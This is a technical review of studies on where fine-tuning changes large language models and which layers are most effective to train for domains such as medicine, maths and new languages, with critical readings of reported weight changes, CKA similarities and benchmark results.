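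A weaker version of the middle-layer account could still be true. Even if each medical fact is spread over many layers, the components that matter for medicine but not for law could be most common in the middle. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much each attention head and neuron contributes to correct medical and legal answers, using the same answer format for both. The next step would be to compare the medical and legal contributions at each depth, with the similarity between two halves of the medical questions as a baseline. If the weaker version is right, medicine and law should differ most in the middle layers, and in the late layers they should be about as similar as the two medical halves.

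## Which layers change when a model is fine-tuned on a domain?

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights shows exactly what training changed. Studies have found the largest changes in late layers, in early layers or in no consistent place, partly because they measure change in different ways. If the middle layers do most of the domain-specific processing, we might have expected medical training to change those layers most instead.

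### Measuring change in weights and activations

The usual measure of weight change is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two versions of a matrix:

‖W_tuned − W_base‖_F = √(sum of the squared changes of all its weights)

For a whole layer, researchers add up the squared changes in all its matrices before taking the root.

This norm does not account for the original size of the weights. Suppose the weights in layer 3 are about 0.01 and training changes each by 0.001, while those in layer 30 are about 0.1 and change by 0.002. If both layers have the same number of weights, the norm is twice as high for layer 30, but the weights in layer 3 changed five times as much relative to their original size (10% against 2%).

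The norm also grows with the size of the matrix. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest changes in the input embeddings and the readout matrix, followed by MLP matrices in layers 21–26. The embeddings and readout have a row for every token in the vocabulary, so their size may partly explain why they ranked first.

To measure change in activations, researchers run the same text through both models. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations a and b:

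cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how each model groups a set of texts. For each model, the experimenter subtracts the average activation and makes a table K of the dot products between every pair of texts. Then

CKA = (sum of K_base ∘ K_tuned) / (‖K_base‖_F ‖K_tuned‖_F)

where ∘ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, perhaps one that favours a chat-style reply, cosine similarity usually falls but CKA stays at 1.

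### Why activations drift apart with depth

The difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations tends to grow with depth even if training changes every layer equally, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose fine-tuning changes each layer's output by a vector of length d. After n layers, the total change has length n × d if these vectors all point the same way, or √n × d, by Pythagoras' theorem, if they are at right angles to one another.

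| After layer | Difference if the changes are aligned | Difference if they are at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d |
| 8 | 8d | 2.8d |
| 16 | 16d | 4d |
| 32 | 32d | 5.7d |

Real changes can fall between these cases or partly cancel out. Changes in earlier layers also alter the inputs to later layers, so the later layers' outputs change even if their weights don't.

Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the stream. If that length stays at 20, d is 0.5, and the changes all point in the same direction, at right angles to the stream, the similarity is 0.98 after layer 8 and 0.78 after layer 32. If the stream grew in proportion to the difference, the similarity would stay constant.

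*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained selected LoRA parameters in Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. Most of these parameters were in the lower layers, but when the study used the logit lens to compare the models before and after training, their predictions differed most in the later layers. This may partly be because the logit lens works poorly on early layers. The study also trained randomly chosen parameters, whose weights changed by similar amounts with almost no effect on the model's predictions, so a large weight change doesn't necessarily change what the model predicts.

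An experimenter could isolate one layer's contribution by giving the base and tuned versions of that layer the same input and comparing their outputs. Most studies instead compare activations from complete runs of the two models.

### The layers that change most may not be the best to train

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, which has 64 layers, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 (a relative depth of 0.88) and then fell to about 0.94. The distance between the two versions' average activations was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five.

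The drift described above may account for part of this late divergence. The distance between averages also depends on the size of the activations, which rose sharply in about the last fifth of the layers in both versions. Even at the end, a CKA of 0.94 means the two models grouped texts in much the same way.

The weight changes are better evidence that late layers change more, since they don't accumulate from layer to layer. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the Frobenius norm of the weight change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. But they measured only the attention matrices. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) also found more than half of the total change in the last third of the layers, in a 120-billion-parameter model with a different design, but attention accounted for only 6% of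 the change.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens toward the input. This may not fully explain which layers change most, because common training algorithms such as AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent size of its training signal, so a layer with a weak signal can still change a lot.

They then swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions to see whether the changes mattered. In the 13B model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions by 0.001 and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are tiny, since 0.001 is one answer in 1,000. The swaps are therefore weak evidence about which layers matter, except that the large changes in the late layers had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy.

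In their main training experiment, they divided each model into five equal segments and attached LoRA to some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters about the same. The table shows which segments worked best for three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Segments trained | Relative depth | Accuracy | Accuracy with LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Second | 0.2–0.4 | 37.5% | 28% |
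| OLMo2-13B | Second to fourth | 0.2–0.8 | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | Second and third | 0.2–0.6 | 32% | 29% |

The best segment in the 7B model is in the lower half of the stack. The paper calls it "upper-middle", but the paper's numbering starts at the input. Training only the first segment gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. Training only the last segment gave 13.5% in the 1B model, compared with 19% for training all layers.

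The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. This may be because many later layers can use a change made 30% of the way through the model, whereas a change in the last few layers can do little more than adjust the output. The difference should matter most for tasks with several steps, which fits Ramnauth and Scassellati's results.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The 13B and 32B models scored lower than the 7B model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format, lowered the scores. The researchers also picked the best combination for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its lead over the single all-layer baseline.

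A finer experiment with ten segments showed a smoother pattern. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, the 13B model scored 45.0% after training in the first segment, 47.7% in the fifth and 38.2% in the last. But if this was the usual yes/no version of the task, all three scores are worse than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that new training overwrites old knowledge in the late layers, whereas Sharma and colleagues traced the start of forgetting to the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues' evidence is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a set of instructions, perplexity was 14.53 before training. It was 14.54 after training the third and fourth segments, 14.61 after the first, 14.65 after the last and 14.70 after training all layers. The order fits their argument, but even the largest increase is only about 1%.

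### Memorised books and the earliest layers

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found the opposite pattern in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The base version can continue parts of well-known books almost word for word, but the instruction-tuned version normally doesn't. They used LoRA to train the tuned version on 1,000 passages from 43 books, then tested it on nine others. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the similarity between the model's continuations and the real text rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The similarity did not improve for two books added to the source library after the model's training data ended.

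The training therefore restored the model's ability to recite books it had already memorised. The weight changes may show which parts of the model control whether it recites, but they don't show where it stores the books.

Ma and colleagues divided the change in each weight by the weight's original value. Large relative changes were heavily concentrated in the earliest of the 80 layers, where they were about seven times as common in attention as in the MLPs. Across the model, about 14% of weights changed by more than 1%, and about 0.15% by more than 100%.

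The researchers conclude that a sparse set of updates was enough, but these percentages don't show that. Suppose training changed all weights by similar amounts, whatever their original size. The weights that started closest to zero would then have the largest relative changes, and about 100 times as many weights would pass the 1% threshold as the 100% threshold. The actual ratio is about 93. To show that the rest of the update was unnecessary, the researchers would have had to remove it and test the model again.

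The early peak could also reflect more weights close to zero in the early layers, rather than larger updates. The peak doesn't directly contradict the late one in OLMo 2, since a layer can have a small Frobenius norm and a large relative change. Reporting both measures for the same training run would settle this.

Which layers change also depends on the training method. *NormTune* (2026) found that LoRA and two similar methods changed weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in earlier layers. The gap in earlier layers appeared on reasoning tasks but not on the other benchmarks. A study that uses only LoRA may therefore underestimate how much full fine-tuning would change the earlier layers.

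### Models tuned for medicine

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared three medical models with the models they were built from. They ran 100 million tokens of medical papers through each one and recorded which MLP neurons were active. The sets of active neurons differed little between the original and medical versions, and the pattern across layers varied by model. The differences rose sharply in the final layers of Llama 3 8B, went up and down throughout Qwen2.5-7B, and peaked early in Phi-3.5 before falling in the final layers.

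The weights also changed little. The cosine similarity between the original and medical weights was 0.9975 for Llama and 0.9998 for the other two. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, its length is about 7% of theirs for Llama and 2% for the other two.

Tanwar and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of weights a tuning vector:

T = θ_tuned − θ_base

They report that subtracting this vector from the medical Llama lowered its average score on ten medical tests from 72.4% to 25.3%. But by definition, subtracting the vector gives back the original model, which scored 69.5% in their own tests. Either the subtraction went wrong or the tests differed, so the drop doesn't measure what medical training added. The medical Llama scored only about 3 points higher than the original model.

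They also asked whether training strengthened directions that the weights already used or added new ones. For each matrix, they calculated the share of the change that lay within the original matrix's main output directions. In Llama, the share was 97.5% for the MLP's down matrix, which turns neuron activations back into a vector for the stream. It was about 28% for the gate and up matrices, which determine how active each neuron is. They conclude that training mostly adds new knowledge through the gate and up matrices.

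However, the shapes of the matrices alone could produce this result. Llama's gate matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so its outputs can cover at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, or 29%. A random change would have about that share of its squared length within those dimensions, and the study's figures appear to be shares of squared length. The same calculation gives 19% for Qwen's gate matrix, and the study reports 19.5%. Llama's down matrix turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so its outputs can cover every dimension and nearly any change would score close to 100%. But in the Qwen models tuned for code and maths, the gate and up matrices scored 33–46%, so training reused existing directions more than a random change would.

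In Qwen, the medical tuning vector was at right angles to those for code and maths. This doesn't mean that the fields use different layers, because two changes can be at right angles even if both are entirely in layer 15, and random changes to billions of weights would also be almost exactly at right angles.

### Sixty tasks in one model

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer: Uncovering Where Multi-Task Learning Happens* (a different paper from Skean and colleagues' *Layer by Layer*), studied more than 60 language tasks, such as translation and summarisation, rather than professional fields. They used LoRA to train one copy of Llama 2 7B on all the tasks and a separate copy on each task alone. They then compared each single-task model with the all-task model and with the original model, measuring CKA on that task's instructions.

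The original model's similarity to the single-task models generally fell with depth, as the drift calculation would suggest. The all-task model had a different pattern, which the researchers divided into three parts:

| Layers (of 32) | Relative depth | Similarity to the single-task models | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.03–0.28 | Often lower than the original model's | Features shared by all tasks |
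| 10–15 | 0.31–0.47 | High for every task | Transition to task-specific features |
| 16–32 | 0.50–1 | Still high, but slightly lower | Refinement for each task |

The middle layers also began to separate groups of tasks more clearly than they did in the original model. This supports half of the middle-layer account, but the later layers separated the groups even more clearly, rather than converging on one general function as the other half predicts.

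However, high similarity may not mean that a layer holds task-specific information. All the tuned models learned to follow instructions, which could make them similar whatever the task. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen compared the all-task model's activations on translation instructions with the translation model's, but not with the summarisation model's. If both similarities were equally high, they would come from instruction-following in general.

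They also used text difficulty as a rough measure of specialist vocabulary. Tasks with harder texts had higher similarity in the all-task model, and this correlation rose quickly between layers 10 and 15, then levelled off. This is close to what the middle-layer account predicts for domain information, but a text can be difficult because of its long words and sentences, without requiring medical or legal knowledge. The three-part division also failed on seven tasks left out of training, where the researchers could not identify any transition layers.

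### Changed layers and important layers

The layers that change most during training may not be the ones the tuned model relies on. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* on four fully fine-tuned models, the largest being Llama 2 7B. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

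They estimated the importance of each connection between components without patching all of them individually. For a connection into component v, the estimate is

importance ≈ |average of (sensitivity of the score to v's input · change in activation)|

where the change in activation comes from hiding the key information in the prompt. For example, if a small change in the input moves the score by three times as much, and hiding the information changes the input by 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.6. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of each model's performance.

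The components on these connections were concentrated in certain layers, but there was little correlation between those layers and the ones where attention patterns or activations changed most. This makes sense if pretraining had already built much of what the task needs, because a component can then be essential to the tuned model even though fine-tuning hardly changed it. The tasks did not compare professional fields, but the same mismatch could arise in a medical model.

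### How small can a sufficient change be?

If a small part of the weight change is enough to produce the new behaviour, most of a depth profile may show side effects of training. An early test of this was Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, on 13 tasks such as sentiment classification. They then looked for the fewest tuned weights that they could copy into the original model while keeping the new skill:

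θ_grafted = γ ∘ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ∘ θ_base

where γ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight. Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, preserved more than 95% of the tuned model's performance.

Copying an equal number of the weights that had changed most worked much worse, so the size of a change was a poor guide to importance even for individual weights. But when Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW as the training algorithm, they found no such small set of weights unless they added a penalty for moving weights away from their original values.

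More recent work on larger models goes further and writes no new values at all. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained models only by choosing which weights to set to zero. Each weight W_ij in the MLP gate matrices gets a trainable number G_ij, and the final model uses

W_ij if G_ij > 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, a smooth curve replaces this sharp cutoff so that G_ij can change gradually.

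After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, Llama 3 8B scored 83.6% on GSM8K with this method and 83.2% with full fine-tuning, up from 60.3% before training. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters also matched full fine-tuning on a set of maths tests. On the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, the method did less well than full fine-tuning (54.4% against 60.5%). In the runs where Lu and colleagues report the number of deletions, the method always deleted less than 0.05% of all weights.

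Deleting weights also worked for chemistry, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on chemistry questions from 32.4% to 70.6%, compared with 71.2% for full fine-tuning. The file listing the deletions was nearly seven times as large as the one for a model of the same size trained on maths, so training on chemistry probably deleted many more weights.

These small changes may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Before training, Llama 3 8B solved 95.3% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 128 attempts, so training mainly made its success more reliable. Teaching a model about a drug that was not in its training data could require larger changes, or changes in other places.

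Lu and colleagues don't report how the deletions are distributed across the layers, but they suggest comparing the weights deleted for different tasks. Under the middle-layer account, masks trained on medicine and law should overlap little in the middle layers and much more in the late ones. Each weight is either deleted or kept, so the comparison would avoid some of the scale problems that affect Frobenius norms and relative changes.

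The number of changed weights also doesn't determine how much the model forgets. On six tests of earlier abilities, the Llama models trained by deletion stayed within one point of their original average. Models trained by the other methods lost up to 5.4 points, even though one of those methods retrained only a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as the deletion method set to zero.

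## Which layers should be trained to teach a domain?

Training some layers and freezing the rest is a more direct test than measuring weight changes. If the middle-layer account is right, training only the middle layers on medicine should work nearly as well as training every layer. Different experiments of this kind have found that the best layers to train are near the start, in the middle, near the end, or at both ends.

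### Five kinds of learning

Ramnauth and Scassellati kept the model and training method the same and varied what they taught. They invented five kinds of rules that Llama-3.1-8B could not have already learned.

| Kind | Example of a rule | Applying it in a new way | Negative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Daxel" means bird | Work out what a daxel is from a sentence about its nest | Is a daxel a chair? |
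| Fact | Norvessa's capital is Lumo | Name the city that governs Norvessa | Is the capital Merin? |
| Policy | If an email has no recipient, ask for one | A follow-up note that names nobody | An email to Maya |
| Cause | Opening Valve A lowers the temperature | An operator triggers the valve in a trial | Someone blocks the valve first |
| Procedure | A device is ready after setup, activation and verification | The same steps in other words | Verification is missing |

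A course in medicine would include most of these. A new drug's name is a word, its dose is a fact, working out how much syrup to give a child is a procedure, and asking for the child's weight when it is missing is a policy.

Ramnauth and Scassellati wrote 25 rules of each kind, trained on 8 or 10 examples per rule and tested on 22 others. They attached LoRA either to all 32 layers or to a window of eight layers in the early, middle or late part of the stack. (Eight layers were in none of the windows.) They calculated three scores:

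acquisition = ½ × (accuracy on direct questions + accuracy on reworded questions)

transfer = accuracy on questions that apply the rule in a new way

boundedness = accuracy on negative controls

The table gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness, in that order, as percentages.

| Kind | All layers | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
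| Fact | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Policy | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
| Cause | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
| Procedure | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

The results for facts go against the middle-layer account. Training the middle window worked only slightly better than training the early one, and training any single window fell far short of training the whole stack, as we would expect if facts depend on layers at many depths. Training the middle window worked much better for procedures, coming within about seven points of training the whole stack on both acquisition and transfer. Policies were easy to teach in any window, but models trained in the late window often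 applied them when they shouldn't have.

Boundedness is the hardest score to interpret. Before training, the model passed almost all the negative controls for words and facts, because the right answer was "no" and it had learned nothing to suggest otherwise. A model that training left inclined to answer "no" would therefore score well on boundedness and badly on transfer questions whose answer is "yes". The early window's results for words (68.0% and 40.6%) fit this pattern. For the other three kinds of rule, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the model rarely gave the equivalent of "no" when another answer was correct. They don't report checking this for words and facts.

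Some scores may also depend on a few question types. Each causal rule had six negative controls, and the middle window scored exactly 50.0% on them in all three runs, so the model probably passed the same three types of question for nearly every rule and failed the other three.

### Extra capacity, repeat runs and other models

LoRA on 32 layers has four times as many trainable parameters as LoRA of the same rank on eight. To check whether this difference explained the results, Ramnauth and Scassellati raised the rank in the eight-layer windows from 8 to 32 and, separately, lowered the rank across all 32 layers from 8 to 2.

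Capacity made little difference for facts. Training the whole stack at rank 2 taught them far better than training the late window at rank 32, with acquisition of 87.2% compared with 50.1%, despite using a quarter as many trained parameters. Capacity mattered more for words, where the whole stack's transfer score fell from 84.9% to 52.9% at the lower rank.

The second test also repeated the main experiment by including the three windows at their original rank of 8. Acquisition scores stayed within five points of the originals, but the other scores changed much more. For words in the early window, transfer rose from 40.6% to 64.2% and boundedness fell from 68.0% to 46.4%. For procedures in the same window, boundedness fell from 44.0% to 11.1%. Differences of 20 points in transfer or boundedness may therefore be noise, but the late window transferred facts much better than the early one in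 both experiments.

Ramnauth and Scassellati then repeated five comparisons on Llama and four other models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Comparison | Score | Models that agreed | Range of differences, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: early over late | Acquisition | 4 of 5 | −47.7 to 20.8 |
| Facts: late over early | Transfer | 5 of 5 | 7.8 to 63.3 |
| Policies: middle over late | Boundedness | 5 of 5 | 10.0 to 25.1 |
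| Causes: middle over early | Transfer | 4 of 5 | 0.0 to 16.2 |
| Procedures: middle over early | Transfer | 5 of 5 | 1.3 to 32.4 |

The exception for words was Qwen2.5-14B, where late layers beat early ones by 47.7 points. The kind of rule accounted for 25.0% of the variation between profiles, and the choice of model accounted for 34.2%. A profile measured on Llama is therefore a poor guide to a different model, even for the same kind of learning.

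Some of the variation between models may come from undertraining. Ten examples per rule suited Llama, but Gemma learned causal rules poorly from that many. When Gemma got 24 examples per rule, acquisition with all layers trained rose from 51.2% to 92.7%.

### Continued pretraining: protect the sensitive layers or train them?

A real domain such as medicine contains far more than twenty-five invented rules. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of general Chinese text and compared training all layers with training only the lower half or only the upper half. The table shows accuracy on two sets of Chinese exam questions.

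| Layers trained | Relative depth | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0–1 | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Lower half | 0–0.5 | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Upper half | 0.5–1 | 25.4% | 25.2% |

Both halves have about the same number of weights, so capacity doesn't explain the difference between them. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and Wu and colleagues don't report the model's score before training. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.9% on CMMLU for Qwen3-1.7B, the next model up in size. The smaller model probably also started well above 28%. If so, all three kinds of training destroyed most of its ability to answer these questions, and training the lower half destroyed slightly less.

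Sample outputs support this reading. The model described New York as the capital of the United States whether its upper or lower half was retrained, so the experiment is better evidence about limiting damage than about teaching.

Wu and colleagues chose to train the lower half because those layers seemed more sensitive. When they set the activations for the example part of a prompt to zero after each layer in turn, the effect on the output varied most from layer to layer among the lower layers. However, erasing earlier tokens does the most harm before attention has copied the relevant information from them. The test doesn't measure how well a layer's weights would learn from new text.

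Zhang, Fang and colleagues also found that the early layers were sensitive, but concluded that training should leave them alone. They measured each layer's importance for general ability as

importance of layer l = loss without layer l − loss with all layers

using general text in English and Chinese. Importance was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. As with other removal tests, some of this early peak may come from a broken format rather than from lost knowledge.

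Their method, ADEPT, copies the least important layers and trains the copies. Each copy starts with zeros in its output matrices, so it adds nothing to the stream until training changes it. Within the copies, parts that matter more for general ability learn more slowly:

learning rate of a part = 2 × (1 − importance of the part) × base rate

A part with an importance of 0.9 gets 0.2 times the base learning rate, and a part with an importance of 0.1 gets 1.8 times the base learning rate.

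The next table shows results after continued pretraining on medical text. MMLU tests general knowledge, MedQA tests medicine in English, and CMB tests medicine in Chinese.

| Model and training | MMLU | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 62.6% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 59.4% | 48.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ADEPT | 62.8% | 50.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 65.3% | 58.9% | 35.6% |
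| Llama 3 8B, all layers | 59.2% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ADEPT | 65.2% | 61.2% | 61.8% |

In Llama, full training raised the Chinese medical score almost as much as ADEPT did, so ADEPT's main advantage was preserving general knowledge. Llama gained 26 points in Chinese medicine but only about two in English medicine. If it had mostly learned medical facts, we would expect a larger gain in English. Its general Chinese score barely moved, so it may instead have learned Chinese medical terms or the style of the exams.

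These results don't show that ADEPT put the new layers in the right place. The study tested placement separately on Qwen3-1.7B, with the adjusted learning rates switched off. Copying the least important layers gave 61.6% on MMLU (general knowledge), 49.2% on MedQA (English medicine) and 64.4% on CMB (Chinese medicine). Spacing the new layers evenly through the stack gave 59.8%, 50.4% and 63.5%. Choosing layers by importance raised the MMLU and CMB scores a little but lowered the MedQA score, so most of ADEPT's advantage on the medical tests may come from the learning rates or from combining the two steps.

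In a further test, ADEPT trained existing layers instead of copies. Its five scores for Qwen3-1.7B are identical to those listed for ordinary LoRA in the main results, probably because of a transcription error, so the apparent finding that the copies are essential may be unreliable.

### Learning mathematics without losing common sense

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, looked for layers that could learn a new task with little damage to other abilities. Their method, LS-LoRA, needs only 100 sample questions and no answers. It measures how much each layer turns the residual stream at the last token:

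s_l = average of cos(h_(l−1), h_l)

The method then attaches LoRA only to layers with a cosine score below 0.85. For example, a layer that changes the stream from (4, 0) to (4, 1) scores 0.97, so the method skips it. A layer that changes the stream from (4, 0) to (4, 3) scores 0.8, so the method trains it.

Layers that changed the direction of the residual stream more also tended to have higher Fisher scores, which measure how much small changes to a layer's weights would affect the probability of the correct answers. The scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end. The method should therefore pick mostly layers near the two ends of the model.

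Pang and colleagues trained four models on maths problems, then tested them on maths and common sense. The table gives the two scores in that order.

| Model | Before training | LoRA on all layers | LS-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% / 33.4% | 51.8% / 25.8% | 52.2% / 31.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0% / 59.1% | 65.8% / 43.8% | 66.9% / 58.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3% / 32.0% | 64.0% / 25.4% | 64.8% / 34.8% |
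| Mistral-7B | 38.1% / 64.4% | 55.4% / 37.0% | 56.2% / 46.2% |

The Llama 3B model gives the clearest result, since LS-LoRA preserved nearly all of its common-sense ability and taught it slightly more maths. Mistral still lost 18 points, and the other two Llama models started close to the roughly 28% expected from guessing.

The Llama-3-8B scores suggest that the commonsense tests partly measure whether a model gives its answers in the required format. After ordinary LoRA training on computer code, the model's commonsense score rose from 32.0% to 61.7%. Training on code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, and probably made it better at following the format. Some of the drop after maths training may likewise have happened because the model got worse at following the format.

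Training fewer layers could preserve earlier abilities no matter which layers are trained. To test this, Pang and colleagues trained the same number of layers as in LS-LoRA but chose them at random. In the 1B model, commonsense accuracy was 31.8% with LS-LoRA, 27.1% with random layers and 25.8% with all layers. They report that LS-LoRA also beat random layers in the other three models, so the choice of layers seems to matter.

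The training method also matters. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions in the original weights, scored 66.2% on maths and 59.0% on common sense when applied to every layer of the 3B model. Ordinary LoRA needed careful layer selection to get a similar result. Combining PiSSA with layer selection raised the scores to 67.6% and 64.7%.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, instead recommend limiting how much the lower layers change and letting the higher ones learn. They argue that world knowledge lies in the lower layers and task knowledge in the higher ones. Their evidence comes from a version of causal tracing that adds noise to random tokens and measures how much restoring each layer helps with the whole answer. The effect was strongest in the lower layers of Llama 2 7B, but higher up in versions fine-tuned on maths or code.

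The tracing shows a difference between models before and after training, but it doesn't establish the claimed difference between world knowledge and task knowledge in the same model. In the original model, answers on maths, code and common sense all depended mostly on lower layers.

A freezing experiment gives more direct support. Zhang, Xie and Zhang trained only a few layers at the bottom or top of Llama 2 7B on maths, then tested it on MMLU and on simple addition and subtraction problems.

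| Layers trained | MMLU | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 3.3% |
| Lowest two | 40.4% | 3.3% |
| Lowest six | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| Highest two | 43.9% | 13.4% |
| Highest six | 43.9% | 17.2% |

Training the top layers taught the model more and did less damage. However, the model's original score of 3.3% on such simple sums suggests that it was failing to give answers in the expected form, a problem that training the top layers is well suited to fix.

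Their full method trains every layer but penalises changes to the lower ones:

loss = task loss + η × sum over layers of w_l‖B_lA_l‖²

where B_lA_l is the LoRA addition in layer l and η sets the overall strength. The weight w_l is 1 in the lowest third of the stack and falls to a small minimum by two thirds of the way up. On the GSM8K maths problems, Llama 2 7B scored 65.3% with this penalty, 60.6% with ordinary LoRA and 66.5% with full fine-tuning. The study has no comparison with an equal penalty on every layer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from protecting the lower layers in particular.

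The evidence on forgetting is weaker. The older Llama 7B scored 29.8% on MMLU before training on commonsense questions. Afterwards it scored 28.3% with the penalty and 23.1% without it. After two more rounds of training on other tasks, it scored 23.6% with the penalty and 23.3% without it. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to preserve even before the training.

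### Reading and writing a new language

In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, training the lower half worked best. Training the upper layers can work best when a model has to write in a language it barely knows. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 machine-translated instructions in Javanese and Sundanese. They started by training two layers at the front or rear of the stack, then added two at a time.

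Training front layers soon let the model translate words out of the new languages, while training rear layers hardly helped. For translation into the new languages, training ten rear layers gave high accuracy, while training ten front layers gave no improvement. The front layers also mattered more for classifying sentiment and answering school questions about the languages.

Salim and colleagues then trained eight layers in different positions. Training the first four and last four (relative depths of 0.03–0.13 and 0.91–1) brought word translation close to the level reached by training the whole model. Translation got worse as they moved the two groups inwards, and when the groups met in the centre, at 0.41–0.63, the model did about as well as before training.

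The middle layers may need little change because the model already has the concepts and only needs new words for them. But the sweeps didn't fully isolate the layers, because Salim and colleagues trained the input embeddings along with the front layers and the readout matrix along with the rear ones. Some of the improvement in writing could come from the readout. Training only the readout would show how much.

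These results suggest another explanation for the contrast between words and facts in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study. In their word task, the model read an unfamiliar word, "daxel", and answered with a familiar one, "bird". In their example of a fact, it had to answer with an invented name, "Lumo". Early layers may have done well with words because the model had to read new vocabulary, and late layers with facts because it had to write it. Asking the model for the new word for "bird" would test this. If the explanation is right, late layers should do better on that question than on the original one.

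Teaching a medical model to understand a new drug's name in a patient's notes may require changing different layers than teaching it to use the name in a reply.

### Reinforcement learning in one layer

All the training described so far used example texts. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, and it may require changing very few layers. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training a single layer this way could match training the whole model. The improvement was concentrated in particular middle layers, which makes this some of the better evidence for the middle-layer account.

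*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also found the largest changes in the middle layers. After reinforcement learning, the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B changed most around layer 12 of 28, a relative depth of 0.43. At that layer, a statistic for how clearly the activations separated the turns of a game fell from 5,285 to 316. The early and late layers were fairly stable. If changes had simply built up along the residual stream, we would expect the largest ones near the end. The study concludes that the training improved features the model already had and created no new higher-level ones.

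Middle layers aren't always the best ones to train. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed much of the benefit, while freezing the early layers gave better results than training all the layers.

*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from late layers in robot control. Its main model combines an 18-layer language model with an 18-layer module that produces movements. Training just one layer of the movement module, at a relative depth of 0.83, did about as well across five simulated tasks as training all the layers in both parts. On three tasks with a real robot, both methods succeeded in all 30 attempts, so those tests were too easy to reveal a difference.

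In the movement module, it may not matter much which layer is trained. On one simulated task, the success rate ranged from 88.0% to 95.3% depending on which of the module's layers Jia and colleagues trained. For layers in the language part, it ranged from 48.7% to 92.9%. They tested only one late layer in each of two other robot models, so those results can't show that late layers are better than middle ones.

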